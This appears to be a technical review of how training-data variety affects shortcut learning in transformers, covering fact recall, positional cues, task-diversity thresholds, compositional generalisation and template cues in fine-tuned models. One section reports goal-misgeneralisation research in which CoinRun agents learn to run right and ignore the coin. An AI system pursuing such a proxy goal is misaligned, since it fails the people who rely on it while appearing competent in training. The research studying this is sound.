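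In this experiment, fixed positions made recall less sensitive to low diversity, even though they have caused trouble everywhere else. The out-of-distribution tests also kept the source and target in the same places, so a rule that relies on those places still worked. The experiment shows that a stable position can help a model separate a fact from its surroundings, but not what would happen if the source and target moved.

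Limited capacity can't explain the failures. A model that links source to target in any template has the lowest possible loss on the training data, whatever the value of DIV. At low diversity, a model that has learned each fact only within its own template also has the lowest possible loss, and training produces this kind of model. Behnia and colleagues don't settle whether more variety rules out the bad solutions or makes the good ones easier to reach.

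The researchers reproduced the problem with only three facts, three templates and six-token sequences. A one-layer model recalled facts perfectly in new templates if each fact had appeared in two templates during training, but not if it had appeared in only one. Using four layers helped somewhat in the one-template case, but this benefit disappeared when they raised the number of facts and templates to five. In the main task, one-layer and ten-layer models showed the same pattern as the four-layer model. Deeper models learned faster, but still failed to recall facts in new templates when DIV was very low.

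### The cost of variety

More templates per fact also made the facts slower to learn, even in familiar combinations. The best level of diversity therefore depended on when training stopped:

- After 3,000 steps, intermediate values of DIV gave the best recall in new templates.
- At 4,000 steps, recall at high values was still improving.
- By 16,000 steps, models trained at high values had made up for their slow start, while those at very low values had made little progress, except in the design with fixed positions.

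A comparison that stopped at 3,000 steps could wrongly suggest that high diversity is harmful. When high-diversity models failed on new templates early in training, they did about as badly in familiar ones, which suggests that they only needed more time. Low-diversity models that failed on new templates had nearly perfect recall in familiar ones, so they had little left to learn from more training of the same kind.

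The delay was smallest when only positions differed between templates. More complicated background statistics slowed the learning of facts, even when the number of facts stayed the same. The models also learned where fact tokens belong before they learned which one to produce, so any delay in learning the positions also delayed learning the facts.

In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with biographies, the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then took longer to learn the rare people. The researchers avoided this trade-off by training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards. The early repetition helped the attention patterns form, and the later, even mixture gave the model time to learn each person's details. The final models stored more facts than models trained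 on an even mixture throughout.

Variety can also use up a model's capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a 35-million-parameter model on 15,000 invented people, with ten wordings per attribute. When trained on biographies alone, the model recalled 83.8% of the facts from biography prompts. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, recall from biography prompts fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100%.

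Howe and Wingate attribute the fall to the formats competing for the model's capacity, most of which went to the less ambiguous one. When they gave each format its own set of tokens, so that the model could not share anything between the two, recall from biographies was 51.5%, higher than with a shared vocabulary. The size of the network may not be the whole reason, because Allen-Zhu and Li's model memorised its biographies with only about half as many parameters per person. Whether a model can learn a second format may also depend on how long and how fast it trains.

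### Which parts of the network fail

Behnia and colleagues also traced the low-diversity failure to particular parts of the transformer. The last layer turns the final internal vector into a score for each possible next token. If the rest of the network had learned the facts and only this layer had adapted to the wrong templates, retraining the layer on varied data should fix the problem.

The researchers took a model trained at a DIV of 0.1 and retrained only its last layer at 0.9. Performance on new combinations hardly improved. When they instead took a model trained at 0.9 and retrained its last layer at 0.1, it performed perfectly. The internal vectors that reach the last layer, usually called *features*, therefore matter more than the data used to train that layer.

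However, when the researchers continued training the whole high-diversity model on low-diversity data, it got worse at new combinations. A one-layer model that began with perfect performance also deteriorated. Training moved away from the good solution even though that solution already fitted the low-diversity data. Training on varied data first therefore does not guarantee that a model will still handle new combinations after later training on uniform data.

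To narrow the problem down further, they trained new models at a DIV of 0.1 but copied some parts from a high-diversity model and held them fixed. The table gives results on new combinations after 10,000 of the 30,000 steps, for the design in which both positions and background statistics differ. Position accuracy is the average of how often a fact token is in the correct place and how often the other places hold background tokens.

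| Parts copied from the high-diversity model | Factual recall | Position accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 54% |
| Last layer | 60% | 59% |
| Attention patterns | 32% | 97% |
| Token embeddings | 5% | 99% |
| Attention patterns and last layer | 83% | 99% |
| Token embeddings and last layer | 89% | 99% |
| All three | 96% | 99.9% |

The ordinary model's scores suggest that it often put the right fact in the wrong place. If nearly all the other places held background tokens, a position accuracy of 54% means that a fact token was in the correct place in only about one output in ten. Yet 48% of outputs contained the right target and no other fact token. Each fact had appeared in only one template during training, so the model may have put the target where that template had put it, though the published averages can't confirm this.

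With good token embeddings alone, by contrast, the model almost always put a fact token in the right place, but it was usually the wrong one. Recall became reliable only when the model had a good last layer and either good embeddings or good attention patterns. A good last layer alone helped temporarily but had not solved the problem by the end of training.

The last layer also caused the slow learning at high diversity. When the researchers froze a well-trained last layer in place and trained only the rest of the model, recall improved at the same speed whether each fact appeared in five templates or nine. The failure at low diversity and the delay at high diversity thus have partly different causes.

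### Evidence from larger models

These are small models trained from scratch on artificial text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found a similar difference between stating a fact and using it. They taught the models invented facts, such as the existence of a metal, zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated a single statement in two formats. The other used 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

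The researchers graded each answer in two ways. One question was whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model passed the lenient test if it answered that the metal melts at temperatures below −10 °C, but the strict test required it to conclude that the vessel would melt. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, and only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

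More repetition did not consistently help with questions that required using the fact. Varied examples helped even when none of them required using it. Training a model on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact in different ways still reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

The same study found a counterpart to the decay of good features. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another and then asked about the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1% if every fact had come as a repeated statement and 46% if every fact had come with varied examples. They then varied the training data for an early fact and for the ten facts that followed it separately:

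| Data for the early fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The early fact survived better when the later training was varied, while how the model had first learned it made no clear difference. Even when the later training was uniform, the fact was often not entirely lost. Among facts taught as repeated statements on which the model failed every question, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained after training on the last fact. Later uniform training had apparently damaged the model's ability to use the fact more than its record of the fact.

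Rewording does not always bring large gains in bigger models. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on 36 new research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the number of tokens about these documents equal across conditions. In a setting close to its original pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions on stated facts before it saw the documents. It reached 37.2% when the originals were repeated and 37.5% when they alternated with nine paraphrases.

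That difference of 0.3 points is much smaller than the rise from 9.7% to 41% in the biography experiment. Lee and colleagues got better results from a broader kind of variety, rewriting the documents as blogs, textbook chapters and forum answers. They found that paraphrases helped only when each training step used a smaller batch of text, which they offer as a reason why earlier studies disagree. Another likely reason is that OLMo-2 had already been trained on a huge amount of varied text. It could store facts from the new documents in ways it had learned elsewhere, as the model in the celebrity experiment did for people with one biography.

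Rote memorisation may also be easier to repair than the biography results imply. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that large language models can memorise associations using a meaningless token and then generalise from them through a carefully designed procedure. Allen-Zhu and Li's negative result covers ordinary fine-tuning on questions, in models previously trained only on biographies.

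Models trained on natural text can store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently phrased questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first.

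The gap was widest for obscure facts. Frontier models had stored nearly as many of these as of popular facts, but their recall rate for them was often more than 25 percentage points lower. We would expect this if obscure facts appear in too few wordings. But obscure facts also appear less often, and Calderon and colleagues did not control the training data, so their results can't separate the effect of few wordings from that of few repetitions.

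## Which kinds of variety help, and how much is enough

In most real data, as with the obscure facts on Wikipedia, several properties change together. A larger dataset usually also has more layouts, tasks and combinations. When experimenters change one of these at a time, the effects range from nearly eliminating the shortcuts to making the model less likely to learn the task at all.

### What "more diverse" can mean

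People use "diversity" for at least six properties of a dataset:

- *Size:* how many examples it contains.
- *Dilution:* how many forms a cue takes when every form still gives the right answer.
- *Counterexamples:* how often the shortcut gives the wrong answer.
- *Balance:* how evenly the examples are divided among classes or tasks.
- *Number of tasks:* how many different rules the model has to tell apart.
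- *Structural coverage:* whether each part of an input appears in training in the positions and combinations that the test will use.

A dataset can be high on one of these and low on another. Here are four made-up datasets for the copying task, in which "fox" and "drum" are the triggers and occur equally often:

| Dataset | Sequences | Filler tokens before and after the pair | Where the triggers occur |
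|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 3 and 3 | Both at the only length |
| B | 600 | Equal, from 3 and 3 up to 8 and 8 | Both at every length |
| C | 600 | 3 and 3 in 540 sequences, 2 and 4 in 60 | Both in each layout |
| D | 600 | Same as B | "fox" up to 5 and 5, "drum" from 6 and 6 |

Dataset A is more than 1,600 times as large as B, but a model that always copies token 5 makes no mistakes on it. A's max-sum ratio is 1, compared with 0.27 for B. B dilutes the halfway rule but contains no counterexamples to it. C has only two layouts and one sequence length, but it is the only dataset with counterexamples, since the halfway rule fails on a tenth of its sequences. D matches B in size, balance and filler lengths, but "drum" never appears in its short sequences.

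One way to predict the effect of new training data is to ask which rules it strengthens. In Kawata and colleagues' model, adding new filler lengths favours induction, adding new triggers favours the shortcut, and adding more sequences in the same proportions doesn't change the balance between the two.

### A coin that was always at the end

Agents trained to play video games can also learn positional shortcuts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and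 ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of these coins while heading elsewhere.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

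The generated levels varied a great deal, but not in the coin's position, which is what separates "go right" from "get the coin". When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test levels. Higher percentages helped further. Levels with a randomly placed coin are counterexamples to "go right", because an agent that only runs right often misses the coin.

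The 2% figure doesn't apply to other tasks. In the sentence-pair data used to train BERT, about 11% of the relevant examples contradicted the word-overlap rule, and BERT still relied on it. Langosco and colleagues studied a maze game in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese, originally always placed in the upper right corner. When they widened the region where the cheese could appear, the agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

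One possible reason is that these counterexamples were mild, since an agent heading for the corner still gets close to cheese that is near it. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of CoinRun levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Distance from the usual place can't fully explain the difference, so the amount of variety needed has to be measured for each task.

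### How many tasks before a model stops memorising them

The copying task always uses the same rule. In other experiments, each training sequence follows one of many rules, and the model has to infer the rule from the sequence. It can memorise the rules in the training data and recognise which one applies, or it can learn a general method that also handles new rules. Memorising counts as a shortcut because it works on new sequences that follow familiar rules but fails when the rule is new.

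In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained models on regression problems, where a model sees input-output pairs and has to predict the output for another input. Each task is a different relation between input and output. They kept the total number of training sequences fixed and varied only the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model performed like an ideal predictor that knows those tasks and no others, so it could not solve new ones. Small transformers had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, above which training looked much the same as with an unlimited supply of tasks.

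Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, investigated what sets such a threshold. Their tasks were *Markov chains*, which generate a sequence by choosing each symbol at random with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. A chain over 10 symbols is therefore a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. The researchers drew a fixed set of K chains, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, and found four regimes:

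| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorising** | Recognises the chain by its symbol frequencies and recalls its table | Recognises the chain by its pairs of symbols and recalls its table |
| **Generalising** | Predicts common symbols more often | Finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts what usually followed |

The method in the bottom right cell is a statistical version of an induction head, and it is the best one for new chains. All the networks started in the bottom left cell. What they did next depended on K:

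- With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorise the chains and never formed an induction head.
- With between 94 and roughly 7,000, they formed an induction head but would eventually replace it with memorised tables if training continued.
- With more than roughly 7,000, they should keep the induction head indefinitely.

The lower threshold arises because the network can learn either to form an induction head or to memorise the chains, and the two compete during training. An induction head took equally long to form at any K above the threshold, while memorising took longer with more chains. As in gradient starvation, whichever mechanism predicts better early on weakens the training signal for the other, even if the other would have been better in the end. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how quickly the network learned each mechanism. Slowing the induction head roughly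 doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the threshold tenfold. At K = 94 itself, the outcome depended on the random starting parameters. Out of 64 networks trained on the same chains, some formed an induction head quickly and others never did.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because a network can store only a limited number of tables. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that recalls the tables cut the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from how long the induction head lasted at smaller K, and a second method gave about 5,000. According to the fitted curve, halving the distance to the threshold makes the induction head last about four times as long. An experiment with 1,000 chains could therefore succeed if training stopped early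 but fail if it continued.

Adding chains helps here because one induction head serves every chain, while memorising requires a separate table for each. In the model of Kawata and colleagues, adding triggers hurt because the positions are shared but each trigger needs its own induction link. The number of tasks is therefore not a guide by itself, and neither 94 nor 2,900 is a target for other data.

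### More ways to build the same kind of phrase

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) measure variety by counting grammatical constructions, since ordinary sentences don't come sorted into tasks. The *type diversity* of noun phrases is the number of different constructions that produce them. "A cat" and "the mice" share a construction, "a cat on a mat" uses another, and "a cat that walked" uses a third. Putting new nouns into the same constructions doesn't raise type diversity.

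They trained small transformers on COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In its training sentences, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" occur only as objects. The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The researchers added other constructions one at a time, but never the tested combination itself. From the third row down, each dataset in this table includes all the constructions in the rows above:

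| Training data | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| Original constructions | 2.1% |
| Original constructions, 60% more data | 1.7% |
| Add phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| Add the same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Add adjectives | 26.0% |
| Add relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% |
| Add plurals | 69.3% |
| Add verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Add two artificial noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

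Size is not the explanation, because the dataset in the second row has as many words as the largest one. Verb tenses also add variety, but not to noun phrases, and the gain of 4 points was less than half the standard deviation between training runs. Variation between runs makes some of the other steps uncertain too. With relative clauses, for example, the standard deviation was 18 points.

Adding other long phrases as both subjects and objects raised accuracy more than adding them only as subjects. Prepositional phrases already occurred in objects, which suggests that position is not the main problem. An earlier study had blamed the failure partly on the model never seeing a prepositional phrase near the start of a sentence. Moisio and colleagues conclude that a model has to see constructions used interchangeably before it treats them as one category and can extend what it knows about some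 members to the rest.

Their second experiment shows that adding the wrong kind of variety can lower accuracy. They built 120 versions of SCAN, a dataset for translating commands such as "look left twice" into sequences of actions, and kept nearly all of them about the same size. The training data contained the verb "jump" only on its own, and the test used it in longer commands. The models almost always failed when no made-up verbs were added to the training data, but reached 93% accuracy with 90 of them. Also adding 90 made-up verb-phrase constructions, similar to "opposite" and "around", reduced accuracy to 76%. With only 10 extra verbs, the same addition raised accuracy from 3% to 14%. In a dataset of fixed size, each new construction leaves fewer examples of the others, which matters most once the training data already has enough variety in its verbs.

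### Familiar parts in unfamiliar places

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) kept the parts the same and varied how they were combined. Their small transformers applied short programs to six-letter strings. A program is a sequence of functions, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or moving each letter one place along the alphabet. The test used the same functions in new sequences. *Direct* models gave only the final result, while *step-by-step* models also wrote out the result of each function.

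Some of the new sequences did the same thing as sequences in the training data. "Sort, then keep the vowels" and "keep the vowels, then sort" both turn "orange" into "aeo", so a model that has learned one can answer for the other without combining the functions in a new way. Pruthi and colleagues call such programs *composition-equivalent*. On programs with six functions, direct models scored close to 0% when no test program had an equivalent in the training data, and 70 to 80% when all of them did.

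Even partial overlap between training and test programs can make a test misleading. The researchers normally treated two programs as equivalent if their results matched on at least 1% of inputs. When they required a match on 95%, the direct models scored 84% on programs that, by that definition, had no equivalent in training. A test can therefore look out-of-distribution because its sequences are new, even though the model has already learned what most of them do.

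In a control experiment, each function replaced letters according to its own random code, so no two programs were equivalent. Direct models scored 0% at every program length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Both had trained on the same variety of programs, so the difference came from seeing the intermediate results.

Step-by-step models had a positional weakness, however. *Module coverage* describes how well the places where each function appears in training match those in the test. For one position in the program, the mismatch is

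sum over functions of (test share × ln(test share ÷ training share))

which is 0 when the shares are equal. Suppose "sort" comes first in 90% of training programs and 10% of test programs, while the other functions keep their relative frequencies. The mismatch at the first position is then 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. "Sort" could still make up the same share of all functions in both sets, so a check of overall balance would miss the problem.

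Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the average mismatch over positions grew. Among step-by-step models, those with absolute position vectors were more sensitive to this mismatch than those with relative ones. A model with absolute vectors may have learned what "sort" does in first place separately from what it does in fourth place, much as the positional links in the copying task are specific to each length.

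Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 to predict the output of ordinary computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the tested functions, and only slightly when it didn't. The programs also differed in length and structure, so this comparison is much less controlled.

### When balanced data do worse

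Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a task that models learned far more reliably from lopsided data. Each sequence contains four five-token strings, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string for the model to label. In some sequences the label is the first token of the string, and in others it is the last. The model has to infer from the four examples which rule applies.

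In balanced training, each rule governed half of the sequences throughout. In imbalanced training, one rule started with 90% of the sequences and its share gradually fell to half. The researchers counted a run as successful if it reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences:

| Training sequences | Balanced | Imbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20,000 in every pass | 22 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |
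| 20,000 new ones in every pass | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

Fresh sequences, the most varied data possible for this task, did not help the balanced runs and may have hurt them. All 20 runs failed, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the true success rate were still 22%. Fresh sequences leave the model nothing to memorise, and Bruijns and colleagues tentatively suggest that some memorising may help the general rule to form.

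The failed runs on the fixed 20,000 sequences appear to have memorised them. Their training loss kept falling, but on new sequences they still gave the first and last tokens about equal probability, so they were right about half the time. With fresh data, memorising could not lower the loss, but the failed runs still did not find the intended solution within 120 passes. If those runs were also guessing between the two tokens, their loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, which left plenty of error to learn from. Failing to find the intended solution is different from learning a shortcut that fits the data, so the result is less of a contradiction than it seems.

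Imbalance may help by letting the model learn one rule at a time. Bruijns and colleagues switched off the second attention layer in the successful models. In models whose imbalanced training began with the last-token rule, accuracy on that rule stayed at 99%, while accuracy on the first-token rule fell to 2%. In models trained on balanced data, accuracy on both rules fell to around half, so both depended on that layer. A constant mixture of 15% and 85% also worked in all five runs, so the proportions do not have to change during training.

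Balance between tasks is separate from variety of layouts. Both training schedules contained the same two rules and drew their strings in the same way. The experiment would need much longer runs to show whether balanced data prevent learning or only delay it, since varied data slowed learning in the fact-recall experiments.

### When a fixed order generalises better

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, report what looks like a direct counterexample to the case for variety. They trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, c?", where the model has to give the answer, 9, without writing any intermediate results. (All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22.)

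Training problems had up to five steps. When the steps always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved all new problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. When the researchers shuffled the steps in the training data, the model solved only about 40% of five-step problems.

However, the longer test problems kept the order used in training. With a fixed order, the variable in each step always comes from the step before, so the model can ignore the variable names. The researchers confirmed that the model relied on this order by limiting how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to the current step, and it recovered quickly once they could also reach the previous result. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. It extends to longer chains because the value the model needs is always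 one step back.

Shuffling removed the dependence on order. The models trained on shuffled steps scored 43%, 38% and 37% on five-step problems in forward, reverse and random order. But they had learned a different shortcut, combining the numbers directly, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. This works in any order, but it fails when a step subtracts a variable, as in "b=3−a". On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

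Counterexamples to the new shortcut were common. After the first step, a quarter of all steps subtracted a variable, so about two-thirds of the five-step training problems contained at least one such step (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68). Memorising those problems was apparently easier for the model than learning to track variables. When the researchers added every possible order of every problem, which increased the dataset from 202,000 examples to 7.6 million, the model overfitted quickly.

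Other kinds of variety worked better. With one set of variable names per problem, the model could not solve its training problems under new names, and a second set of names fixed this. Adding distinct problems also helped. In a larger model that started from pretrained parameters, accuracy on the hardest five-step problems, where every possible step subtracted a variable, rose from 5% to 25% when the number of problems doubled, and to 47% when the number of five-step problems then grew tenfold. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data don't fix the underlying flaw, but the ninefold rise in accuracy suggests that too few distinct problems were part of the cause.

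Two experiments could show how far these results conflict with the case for variety. The first would test the model trained on a fixed order with shuffled problems. If it always takes the value from the previous step, it should fail on them, and it would have succeeded on longer problems only because the shortcut still worked there. The second would start training with a fixed order and then gradually shuffle the steps, using enough distinct problems to make memorising difficult. If that model learned to track variables, this would suggest that shuffled data causes trouble because the right rule is hard to learn from a random start, and that the order in which a model sees its training data matters as much as the amount of variety.

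## Position and template shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning is the last stage of a language model's training and often uses the least varied data. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens of varied text, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain a few thousand examples that one team wrote in one format. If a lack of variety produces shortcuts, they should be common in fine-tuned models. But a pretrained model can already do much of what the small models in the earlier experiments had to learn from scratch, which might protect it from learning shortcuts.

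### One grammatical pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 3 trillion tokens. The 21,606 fine-tuning examples covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, in four subject areas. Each kind of fact had its own fixed part-of-speech pattern. The wording was deliberately vague so that no word such as "located" would reveal the subject area. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

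The tests used five variants of each prompt, the four from the earlier Paris example and one with antonyms:

| Variant | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | None |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | New words, same pattern and meaning |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same pattern, opposite or broken meaning |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same pattern, random words |
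| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Same meaning, new pattern |

Each variant came in two versions, one with a template from the fact's own subject area and one with a template borrowed from another area. These are the accuracies for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2:

| Model | Template from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
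| 1B | Own area | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Another area | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | Own area | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Another area | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Own area | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Another area | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Every model scored 0.90 to 0.94 on exact, synonym and antonym wordings when the template came from the right area. A template from another area lowered these scores by 0.37 to 0.54. Larger models were not less affected, and the largest lost slightly more on the exact wording than the smallest. Larger models did handle paraphrases better within the right area. The base versions of OLMo-2, which had no earlier instruction tuning, gave similar results.

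Shaib and colleagues conclude from the antonym scores that grammar can override meaning, but the prompts give some reason to doubt this. In the antonym version of the country template, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from its country, and lacking a detachment is not far from having a connection. The disfluent prompts also keep the grammatical pattern, yet accuracy on them was at most 0.24 in the right area. To answer correctly, the models therefore needed the prompt to resemble a normal sentence as well as follow the pattern.

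The fall with borrowed templates is also hard to interpret, because the wording is so vague that the template may be the only sign of which fact to give. One test prompt was "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the model answered "province". In training, the answer after that template had always been the kind of thing the subject is, so "province" is a sensible answer. The model had clearly learned to use the template cue, but the prompt contained few other cues. Most real prompts include a word such as "country" or "genre" that makes the requested fact clear, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would follow the template instead of such a word.

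The large drops also show that memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, can't fully explain the high scores on distorted prompts. But the models still correctly answered 40 to 51% of exact prompts with a borrowed template, and memorisation could explain many of those answers.

The study didn't test training data in which each kind of fact appears in several patterns, so it can't show that variety would prevent the problem. According to MIT, the researchers left possible fixes, including more varied templates, for later work. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) comes closer to a test. It varied how strongly question templates correlated with an attribute, such as profession, in fine-tuning data about invented people. As the correlation grew stronger, the model correctly answered fewer questions about people it should have known, and a standard check for made-up answers, based on the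 probability the model assigns to its own words, went from almost perfect to very poor.

### Weaker evidence from released models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data with a fixed set of templates for each task. They did not know which combinations of example and template each model had trained on, so they inferred this from its answers. They counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain otherwise. They then reworded the templates and tested the models again.

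The table shows accuracy at judging whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, and at judging whether one sentence implies another. Each cell lists the in-domain score first.

| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, antonym | Implication, synonym | Implication, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
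| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

Sorting the templates by the model's own results makes a gap likely even without a shortcut, because some templates are harder to understand than others, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on a version with synonyms. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on both tasks. Its in-domain scores on tweets were 0.46 for antonyms and 0.15 for disfluent prompts. By the researchers' criteria, such low scores suggest that it relies on particular words rather than on grammar. The samples may also be very small, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's scores on tweets are multiples of a sixth or a ninth, as they would be if each score came from six or nine prompts.

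On the implication task, Llama-4-Maverick showed almost no gap for any variant. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation of the examples, but pure memorisation should give the same score for every variant, and the model scored 0.84 with synonyms and 0.53 with antonyms. It may have inferred the task from the two sentences, in which case the small gap is a sign of robustness.

The study did not include reasoning models. It reports that relying on grammatical patterns can make a model less reliable at refusing harmful requests, so the issue affects safety as well as accuracy.

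### Tracing cues to real fine-tuning data

To find out whether a cue comes from the training data, researchers need to see and change the data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Chunky Post-Training*, using Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all its fine-tuning data. Developers usually assemble such data from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose and style, so a model can learn to associate a dataset's style with its purpose. For example, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds with code to formally worded questions that are unrelated to code.

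Format alone can also change how the model answers. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction examples in Tülu 3's training data, with labels such as "Context:". Those examples include instructions to give short answers such as "YES", but the rewritten questions did not. Tülu 3's answers still became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new format did not make the questions much harder.

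Tülu 3's fine-tuning set contains about 940,000 examples, so a large and varied dataset does not prevent this. As with the invented biographies, variety across the dataset helps little if each behaviour always appears in the same form.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to correct the false assumption in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod if the question had the same form. Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the mistake, and so did adding questions of the same form about true inventions. The added questions are counterexamples to the rule "deny whatever this kind of question assumes". Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

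Later training may not remove a model's reliance on such a cue. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. About 65% of that dataset's answers use a software package that Tülu 3 can't run, so the model sometimes invents the package's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions made the model use the package 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, even after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

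### Positions that follow the training data

Models that search documents provide a similarly direct test of positional shortcuts. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* reports fine-tuning eight pretrained models on about 41,000 examples per run. Depending on the run, the passage that answered the query was always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each place. Training set size and document lengths stayed the same.

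All eight models did best when the answer was in the position their training data had favoured. When the answer was near the start of a document, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 (1 is a perfect ranking) after training on examples with answers at the beginning, and 0.415 after training on examples with answers at the end. When the answer came much later, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. Even a model without explicit position encoding developed the bias.

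Balancing the answer's position in the training data made the models much less sensitive to where the answer was. After its worst uneven training, Qwen3-0.6B scored 41% lower at its weakest position than at its strongest. After balanced training, the difference was 7%. On these tests, the balanced models performed similarly to or better than the others on average. A rule that looks only at the beginning fails on two-thirds of the balanced examples, so variety here supplies counterexamples as well as diluting the cue.

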